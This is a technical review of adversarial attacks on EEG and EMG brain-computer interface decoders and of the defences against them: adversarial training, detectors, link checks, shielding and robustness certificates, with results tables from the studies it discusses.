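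In 2024, Chen, Wang and Wu combined alignment with adversarial training. Alignment makes different users' trials more alike, which helps the decoder tell commands apart. Adversarial training then makes it harder for an attack to change the decoded command. They tested the combination on five datasets of motor imagery and evoked responses with EEGNet, DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet, and reported that it can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked trials at once.

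Chen, Jia and Wu (2025) followed this up by benchmarking such defences in *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*. According to a review from the same group, *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), alignment is essential for improving both kinds of accuracy together, and data augmentation, which creates artificial variations of the training trials, improves both further.

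Adversarial training may still reduce accuracy, with alignment merely making up for the loss. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) aligned the data for every method they compared, so their results can be used to separate the two effects. They trained EEGNet on all but one person in each dataset and tested it on the person left out. The table gives accuracy on clean trials, averaged over the possible labels. Its last column is for SAFE, their own method, which adds two techniques to adversarial training.

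| Task | Guessing (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | SAFE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | 16.7 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| Four imagined movements | 25 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| Two imagined movements | 50 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Evoked responses, healthy people | 50 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Evoked responses, people with ALS | 50 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

Even with alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. The loss was small on three of them but almost ten percentage points on the fourth, which had the hardest task, with six imagined movements. A decoder trained on its own user's data may do better than these decoders, which were used on people whose data they had not been trained on.

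Alignment can also distort the perturbation budget. Multiplying by *R*^(−1/2) amplifies any combination of channels in which the user's EEG varies little. For example, if two neighbouring electrodes normally record almost the same voltage, alignment magnifies the small difference between them. An attacker could target that difference with a faint disturbance at the electrodes. A fair test therefore has to add the perturbation before alignment and state its size in microvolts.

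### Can software recognise a perturbed trial?

A manufacturer can add a detector that rejects perturbed trials instead of making the decoder more robust. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, were the first to test such a detector on EEG. They calculated three statistics from the decoding network's output and trained a simple classifier on each.

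To estimate Bayesian uncertainty, the software runs the same trial through the decoder's network many times, randomly switching off some units each time, and calculates how much the outputs vary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the trial lies from the average trial for the nearest command, relative to the usual spread of trials.

Local intrinsic dimensionality looks at the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between a trial and its *k* nearest neighbours:

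LID = −1 / [average over *i* of log(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ)]

If the neighbours fill a space of *d* dimensions evenly, this value is about *d*. Clean trials tend to vary mainly along a few directions, and a perturbation pushes a trial in other directions, which raises the value. Chen and Wu calculated it within batches of 100 trials, so a live system would need a stock of recent trials known to be clean.

They attacked three networks with a budget of 0.1 on standardised signals. They used the one-step and multi-step gradient methods and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the decoder. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed trial looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Each range covers the three networks and, in the black-box rows, three substitutes as well.

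| Task | Attack | Uncertainty (%) | Dimensionality (%) | Distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error response | One-step | 92–100 | 89–96 | 67–94 |
| Error response | Multi-step | 94–100 | 90–97 | 71–94 |
| Error response | Carlini–Wagner | 70–77 | 82–91 | 85–92 |
| Error response | Black-box | 48–61 | 57–79 | 48–53 |
| Motor imagery | One-step | 61–73 | 77–92 | 64–92 |
| Motor imagery | Multi-step | 66–92 | 56–95 | 75–97 |
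| Motor imagery | Carlini–Wagner | 56–63 | 72–80 | 69–82 |
| Motor imagery | Black-box | 46–71 | 62–87 | 53–81 |

These figures are AUCs rather than detection rates, which depend on how many false alarms the user will accept. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and perturbed trials follow bell curves of equal width, and the robot may reject at most 1% of clean trials. A detector with an AUC of 97% would then catch about 63% of perturbed trials, compared with about 30% at an AUC of 90% and about 7% at 72%.

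The Carlini–Wagner perturbations fooled the decoders almost every time and were harder to detect than the one-step perturbations, probably because they were 8 to 19 times smaller. The black-box figures are lower partly because the test also included perturbations that had failed to change the label, and missing those matters less than missing one that moves the robot.

Chen and Wu also tested detectors trained only on one-step perturbations against other attacks. The detectors worked about as well on multi-step perturbations, which are computed in a similar way. On Carlini–Wagner perturbations of error responses, the dimensionality and distance detectors still reached 79% to 91%, but the uncertainty detector fell to between 23% and 31%. A value below 50% means that the detector scored the perturbed trials as less suspicious than the clean ones.

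Chen and Wu suggest combining detection with adversarial training, because a detector is better at catching large perturbations and an adversarially trained decoder is better at withstanding small ones. The decoder could then be trained against smaller perturbations and lose less accuracy on clean signals. *Adversarial resilience in EEG-based BCI systems* (2025) presents a later design that screens out adversarial signals before classifying the normal ones.

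### An attacker who knows about the detector

None of the attacks in that experiment tried to avoid detection. If the attacker knows that the detector calculates a suspicion score *S*, the perturbation can aim for two goals at once by maximising

*J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) − λ · *S*(*x* + *δ*), with |*δ*(*c*, *t*)| ≤ ε

The first term pushes the decoder towards a wrong label, and the second makes the trial look ordinary. The attacker raises λ until the trial passes the detector and lowers it if the perturbation no longer changes the label. This requires the gradient of *S*, which is easy to get for the distance detector. Chen and Wu calculate it to sharpen the difference between clean and perturbed trials, and an attacker could follow it in the direction that hides the perturbation.

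Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017. According to Chen and Wu, a detector that used Bayesian uncertainty was among the hardest to bypass, but on EEG, Bayesian uncertainty was the statistic that failed worst on an unfamiliar attack.

Keeping the detector secret would help for a while, but an attacker who buys the same product can study it. An attacker may also want to trigger the detector deliberately. If a wheelchair ignores the signals its detector rejects, a crude disturbance can block a command to stop. The robot therefore still needs a safe response to rejected signals.

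### Does a smaller decoder resist attacks better?

One successful attack is enough to prove that a decoder is vulnerable. Showing that a decoder is robust requires stronger attacks, because a weak attack may fail even against a vulnerable decoder.

*AERIAL* examined whether compressing a decoder for a small device also protects it from attack. Compression can mean pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, or quantisation, which stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. The test used recordings of nine people imagining four movements. The attack took 20 steps of projected gradient descent from each of five random starting points, with changes to the standardised signals limited to only 0.005.

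Compressing EEGNet and ShallowConvNet made almost no difference to their accuracy under attack. The full EEGNet was right in 57.4% of clean trials and 22.8% of attacked ones. With half its weights removed, it was right in 58.4% and 23.6%, and with 8-bit numbers, in 57.4% and 22.6%. All three versions did slightly worse than guessing when attacked. The full ShallowConvNet was right in 42.4% of trials under the same attack.

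With 70% of its weights removed, EEGNet was already at about chance level before the attack, and its accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 24.0% under attack. This was the smallest drop of any version, so the drop alone would make this version look the most robust. Studies of defences therefore need to report accuracy on clean signals as well.

The team checked whether rounding had hidden the gradient that the attack relies on by computing perturbations on the full-precision EEGNet and applying them to the 8-bit version. If rounding had hidden the gradient, these perturbations should have done clearly more damage than a direct attack on the 8-bit version. Accuracy was 22.8% with the transferred perturbations and 22.6% with the direct attack, so the direct attack was working properly. In a preliminary test, 10, 20 and 50 attack steps all led to the same accuracy.

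The team also ran the 8-bit decoders on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, and their labels matched those of the simulated versions in 95% to 98% of trials. The attack was easily strong enough to support the conclusion that 8-bit storage and moderate pruning are not defences. Pruning half the weights made perturbations transfer slightly less well. Those computed on the full ShallowConvNet caused 90% as much loss in the pruned version as a direct attack did, a difference too small to rely on.

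### More accurate under attack than without one

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* reaches a far more optimistic conclusion about a small convolutional network that classifies spectrograms. The network's accuracy was 88.2% on clean data and 73.0% after a one-step attack. The same table also lists accuracies of 100.0%, 99.99% and 99.94% at perturbation strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. DeepConvNet classified only 47.7% of clean trials correctly, but its listed accuracy at a strength of 0.1 is 99.4%.

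A perturbation designed to cause errors should not double a decoder's accuracy. The very high accuracies seem to belong to networks trained on perturbed data, since one figure is captioned as a "Robust Model", although the conclusion lists adversarial training as future work. This may be the effect Kurakin and colleagues found in image classifiers, where one-step perturbations leak the true label to a network trained on them.

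The paper instead attributes the results to the spectrograms, consistent training settings and averaging over ten networks. It mentions tests with projected gradient descent but reports results only for the one-step method, so the leaked label remains a possible explanation. A simple check would be to run the multi-step attack with the decoder's predictions in place of the true labels. The perturbations were also added to spectrogram images rather than to voltages, and an attacker at the electrodes may not be able to produce the same images. The experiment therefore does not establish that a lightweight network is safer.

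### Robust training without sharing brain recordings

SAFE combines adversarial training with federated learning, in which each participant's recordings stay on their own device. Each device trains a copy of the decoder and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. Jia and colleagues also normalise the signals inside the network with the mean and spread of the current batch of trials, so that the decoder adapts to each user. Before each training step, they shift the network's parameters in the direction that most increases its error, which favours decoders that do not depend on very precise parameter values.

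The attacks were considerably stronger than those on the lightweight network. The three white-box attacks were the one-step method, projected gradient descent, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two black-box attacks, RayS and Square, searched for perturbations by querying the decoder. The white-box attacks could perturb the signal by up to 5% of its standard deviation, and the black-box attacks by up to 10%.

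Jia and colleagues switched the techniques on and off to find out what each contributed. The table shows accuracy averaged over the possible labels for two of the five datasets.

| Task | Techniques used | Clean (%) | White-box attacks (%) | Black-box attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | None | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Six imagined movements | Normalisation only | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
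| Six imagined movements | Adversarial training only | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Six imagined movements | All three | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |
| Evoked responses | None | 77.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Evoked responses | Normalisation only | 81.2 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| Evoked responses | Adversarial training only | 79.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Evoked responses | All three | 81.6 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

The combination improved all three kinds of accuracy on both tasks, and SAFE had the best average clean accuracy on all five datasets. The white-box gains are the best-supported evidence for a defence in the 2026 work on EEG because the tests included AutoAttack. But the gains are modest, and with six imagined movements the decoder was still wrong in almost three out of four attacked trials. These figures are also averages, and an attacker would choose whichever attack worked best.

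Jia and colleagues emphasise that the black-box attacks hardly affected SAFE, which they consider important because real attackers seldom know the whole model. But this is weak evidence that SAFE is robust, because the same attacks also hardly affected a clearly vulnerable decoder that used normalisation alone. They lowered that decoder's accuracy on the six movements only from 42.3% to 40.9%, while the white-box attacks cut it to 12.9%.

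One possible reason is that the tests processed trials in batches of eight. Each trial's label depended partly on the other seven, which could interfere with an attack that works by making small changes and checking whether the answer improves. A live robot can't wait for eight four-second trials before it moves. It could normalise each new trial with the previous seven instead, but an attacker might disturb those earlier trials to influence the next command. The experiments did not include such an attack.

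### Checking the link and shielding the leads

Adversarial training prepares a decoder only for perturbations within the size limit used in training. It does not help against a radio signal strong enough to imitate a command, or against someone who replaces the EEG signal on its way to the computer.

Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021), in *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface*, designed a check for the link between headset and computer. Both sides share a secret starting value and use it to pick the same channels at random. If the voltages on two of them are *a* and *b*, the headset sends *b* unchanged along with two mixtures:

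*p* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*) and *q* = *ab*/(*a* − *b*)

The computer can recover *b* from the mixtures alone, because 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 2/*b*. If the result does not match the *b* it received directly, someone has changed the data.

In a simulation with recordings from five people, this check detected 99.996% of attacks. The attacks were either random noise or fake P300 responses made from other people's EEG, and they lowered the accuracy of the unprotected decoders by only 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The check does not depend on the form of the disturbance, so it should also detect a carefully computed perturbation added on the link. It relies on the attacker not knowing the secret value. Like encryption, it does not stop a false voltage that enters through an electrode.

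Protecting the electrodes requires hardware. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* recommends physical shielding and sensors that halt a device when they detect abnormal electromagnetic conditions. It stresses that no single measure is enough. The false voltage in an amplifier grows with the square of the radio wave's amplitude, so a shield that cut the amplitude to a tenth would cut the false voltage to a hundredth.

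This estimate holds only if the wave can't get around the shield. The electrodes have to touch the skin, so a shield cannot enclose them completely, and the user's body can also pick up radio waves. Shields that stop radio waves may still let slow magnetic fields through. The survey cites an experiment that used magnetic fields to extract information from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. No one has yet measured how well a wearable shield would protect an EEG headset or an EMG armband against a real attack.

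## Can robustness be guaranteed?

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. A guarantee is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the decoder's label for a particular trial, however the attacker computes it. This size is called the trial's certificate.

Checking every possible perturbation exactly takes far too long for a network of useful size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a faster approach in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If engineers know an upper limit on a network's sensitivity, they can calculate a certificate for each decision from the scores the network already produces.

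### How a limit on sensitivity protects a label

A decoder has the Lipschitz constant *L* if, for every window *x* and every perturbation *δ*,

‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*δ*‖

Here *F*(*x*) is the list of scores for all commands. The double bars stand for ordinary geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. With *L* = 2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the scores by at most 0.2.

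A budget ε in this measure limits the length of the whole perturbation, not the change to each value. In a large window, small changes add up to a considerable length. For example, changing each of 5,632 numbers by 0.05 gives a length of 0.05 × √5,632 ≈ 3.75.

Suppose a prosthetic hand's decoder gives "close" a score of 2.0, "open" 0.6 and "rest" −0.3. An attacker has to close the gap of 1.4 between the top two. The shortest way is to lower "close" by 0.7 and raise "open" by 0.7, which moves the list of scores by √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99. In general, closing a gap *M* takes a movement of at least *M*/√2, so the label cannot change as long as

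*L* · ε < *M*/√2, which is the same as ε < *M*/(√2 · *L*)

If *L* is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.99 can change this label. If *L* is 100, the certificate shrinks to 0.0099.

A large gap therefore does not protect a decoder that is very sensitive. Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on the same picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to close it. A network with *L* = 1 was certified against perturbations of length up to about 0.24.

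### Why the limit is often uselessly high

In the earlier example of a linear decoder with 5,632 weights of 0.01, *L* is 0.01 × √5,632 ≈ 0.75. A perturbation of length 3.75 can then shift the score by at most 0.75 × 3.75 ≈ 2.8. The matched perturbation shifted it by the full 2.8, because the limit is exact for linear decoders.

For a deep network, even estimating *L* closely is hard. The simple method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch any input, then multiply these factors. Seven layers that each stretch by a factor of up to 3 give an estimate of 3⁷ = 2,187.

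The true constant can be much smaller, because one layer may shrink the input that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch an input by a factor of 2, so the simple method gives 4, but together the layers change nothing, so the true constant is 1.

Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, which many newer networks use to relate different parts of the input, have no finite constant. Designers can modify these layers. *LEL* (2025), for example, presents an EEG decoder for emotions that constrains its attention layers, which is meant to make training more stable and help the decoder cope with noise.

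### Gesture networks without negative weights

In a master's thesis, Neacșu (2019) calculated the simple limit for an EMG decoder. The software extracted 64 features from each 250-millisecond window of an eight-electrode armband's signals, and a network with six hidden layers used them to identify one of seven gestures. The network was right 99.78% of the time, but its limit was about 1.6 billion. Even a gap of 10 between the top two scores would give a certificate of only about four billionths.

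Multiplying the layers' weight matrices first, and then finding the most that the result can stretch an input, gives a smaller number. In an ordinary network, however, that number can be too small to be a valid limit. Take a tiny network with one input *u*:

*F*(*u*) = max(*u*, 0) − max(*u* − 1, 0)

The two copies of *u* have weights of 1 and −1, which cancel when multiplied out, so the calculation gives a sensitivity of 0. But when *u* is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, so the output rises exactly as fast as *u* and the true sensitivity is 1.

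If no weight is negative, nothing cancels. The nonlinear steps between the layers can only pass a change on or weaken it, so the network is never more sensitive than the product of its weight matrices. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) proved this in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* for networks that apply the nonlinear step to each unit separately. They also gave an example in which the rule fails because the step mixes two units.

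Neacșu retrained the gesture network with non-negative weights. When each layer could stretch its input by a factor of at most 1, accuracy fell to 71.43%. Limiting only the product of the layers' weight matrices improved the results by more than 10%, because one layer could then stretch the signal if another shrank it. However, this made training much slower.

Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu (2024) developed the method further in *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* and tested it on four public datasets, up from two in an earlier version of the paper. The following table, from Neacșu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms* (2023), gives the Lipschitz constant at several levels of accuracy for the most effective of six training methods.

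| Gestures | 75% correct | 80% correct | 85% correct | 90% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.96 | – | – |
| 53 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.88 | – | – |

The least effective method needed a constant of 350 million to reach 95% accuracy on the seven gestures. Higher accuracy required a more sensitive network on every dataset, as did a larger set of gestures.

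For the attack tests, Neacșu chose a seven-gesture network with a constant of 0.87 and an accuracy of 92.95%, which is 6.8 percentage points below the best ordinary network. The chosen network makes an error in about one window in 14, compared with one in 450 for the ordinary network. A user would notice the difference every day, even if no one attacked the device.

Neacșu and colleagues report that limiting the constant made the decoder more robust to random noise in the raw EMG and to five white-box attacks, including the one-step gradient method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They compared the constrained network with the best ordinary network and with another ordinary network that had 92.99% accuracy. The second comparison is fairer because those two networks are almost equally accurate when not under attack. The constrained network also did better than a conventionally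 trained one in a trial with ten able-bodied volunteers.

The number of gestures that are safe from a given perturbation depends on the gaps between the decoder's scores as well as on its Lipschitz constant of 0.87. Dividing every score by ten would cut the constant to 0.087, but it would also shrink the gaps tenfold, so each certificate would stay the same. A buyer comparing two decoders would therefore need the certificates themselves.

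The guarantee also covers only changes to the 64 features, whereas an attacker at the electrodes changes the voltages they are calculated from. Some common EMG features change abruptly when the voltage changes slightly. For instance, if the voltage stays close to zero, a tiny disturbance can add many zero crossings. A guarantee for the whole device would also have to limit how much the features can change when the voltages do.

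### A bound that held while the decoder failed

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) argues that a decoder can pass a certificate check and still be unsafe. Bindra used public EEG recordings of nine people imagining four movements. For each person, Bindra trained three decoders on one session and tested them on another. The decoders were EEGNet, which is a neural network, and two linear classifiers that used common spatial patterns, one of them with the filter-bank version.

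Bindra attacked all three decoders with 40 steps of projected gradient descent from two starting points. The table gives the percentage of trials that each decoder still classified correctly, averaged over the nine people; guessing would give 25%.

| Budget ε | EEGNet | Common spatial patterns | Filter-bank version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 59.4 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| 0.05 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
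| 0.10 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 37.3 |
| 0.50 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

EEGNet lost 26 percentage points at ε = 0.25 and 42 at ε = 0.5. Bindra does not state how the attack measured ε. It was probably the length of the whole perturbation, because EEGNet lost fewer than six points here at ε = 0.05 but more than 50 when Zhang and Wu changed each value by 0.05. If so, the perturbations were extremely faint, since a length of 0.25 spread over 20,000 values typically changes each one by less than 0.002.

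Bindra also calculated *L* for EEGNet by multiplying the limits of its layers, and checked whether the attacks had moved the scores by more than *L* · ε. They had not, for any of the nine people at any budget, so the "certificate" remained valid even though the accuracy collapsed.

This check could hardly have failed. The scores of a decoder with constant *L* cannot move by more than *L* · ε, so a failure would only have revealed a mistake in calculating *L*. Suppose *L* is 1,000, ε is 0.25, and the gap between the top two scores is 2. The check then allows the scores to move by up to 250, so an attack that moves them by 5 would pass even though it could easily change the label.

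The label is guaranteed only when the gap exceeds √2 · *L* · ε, or about 354 in this example. Bindra also ran this check, and it certified no trials at any budget above zero. It therefore gave no assurance about EEGNet, which is appropriate for a decoder that fails so easily. The false assurance came from treating a limit on how far the scores can move as a guarantee that the label won't change.

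Bindra acknowledges much of this, calling the finding "a gap, not a contradiction", explaining that the bound does not cover correct labels, and naming the loose estimate of *L* as part of the cause. But the abstract also describes the gap as independent of decoder type, which the experiment does not support. Bindra attacked the two older decoders but never calculated a bound for them, so the results for those decoders show that they are vulnerable, not that a certificate missed the vulnerability.

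Trials that are not certified may still be robust. At ε = 0.05, the certified share was zero, but EEGNet still classified 53.7% of trials correctly under attack. The share of trials on which it is both correct and robust therefore lies between 0% and 53.7%. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better estimate of *L* could raise the lower bound. Bindra suggests estimating the sensitivity only near real EEG signals, where it may be much smaller than the global limit.

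### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to calculate *L* for the network. The software adds random noise to the same window many times, runs the decoder on each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common labels appear with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the label cannot change as long as

ε < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

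where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the certificate is about 0.13.

This works with any decoder, but the software has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Each decision also requires many runs of the decoder, which may be too slow for controlling a robot.

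The certificate can also be small compared with a realistic attack. A change of 0.05 to each of 5,632 values has a length of 3.75, almost 30 times the 0.13 in the example. More noise would enlarge the certificate only if the decoder could still recognise the command. In Bindra's tests, Gaussian noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8% at the lowest severity and to 28.5% at the highest. Training the decoder on noisy signals could help it tolerate the noise.

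### What a regulator should ask about a certificate

A regulator who receives a certificate for an EEG wheelchair should first check whether it guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the chosen command, or only limits how far they can move the decoder's scores. Even a guarantee about the command does not show that the command is correct. If the decoder mistakes "left" for "right", a large certified radius only means that perturbations within it will not correct the mistake. Brau and colleagues therefore use the share of test trials that are both correctly classified and certified at a given ε. By this measure, Bindra's EEGNet would have scored 0% at every ε above zero.

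The manufacturer also has to state ε in terms that relate to the device. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum ε, so a company could choose one small enough to produce an impressive percentage. Suppose the software scales signals so that 10 µV becomes 1, and a certificate covers perturbations up to a length of 1. An attacker could then add 10 µV to a single value, or about 0.13 µV to each of 5,632 values, and stay within the certified limit. If the software filters or aligns the signals before decoding, the limit at the electrodes may be quite different.

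The share of certified trials also depends on who was tested. A new user or a shifted electrode can produce smaller gaps between the scores, and therefore smaller certificates. The software can calculate a certificate for each new window, so a wheelchair could reject commands whose certificates are too small, but it would also reject some of the user's genuine commands.

Even when the mathematics is right, the program that issues the certificates may contain errors. One common way of calculating how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, it underestimates *L* and issues too large a certificate. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the software for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the software certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits,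 but perturbations within the certified size fooled the model more often than that figure allowed.

A sound certificate covers only disturbances no larger than ε, and a disturbance's length is a poor measure of how harmful it is. In Bindra's tests, shifting the EEG by 32 samples changed almost every value in the window but lowered EEGNet's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Losing some channels, as when electrodes come loose, cut accuracy to between 31% and 44%, depending on the severity. A certificate for small perturbations would normally cover neither the shift nor the lost channels.

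The certificate would not cover a forged command either. A convincing copy of the EEG signal for "turn left", sent by radio, may have a large certified radius itself, so the faint remains of the user's real EEG could not change the label back.
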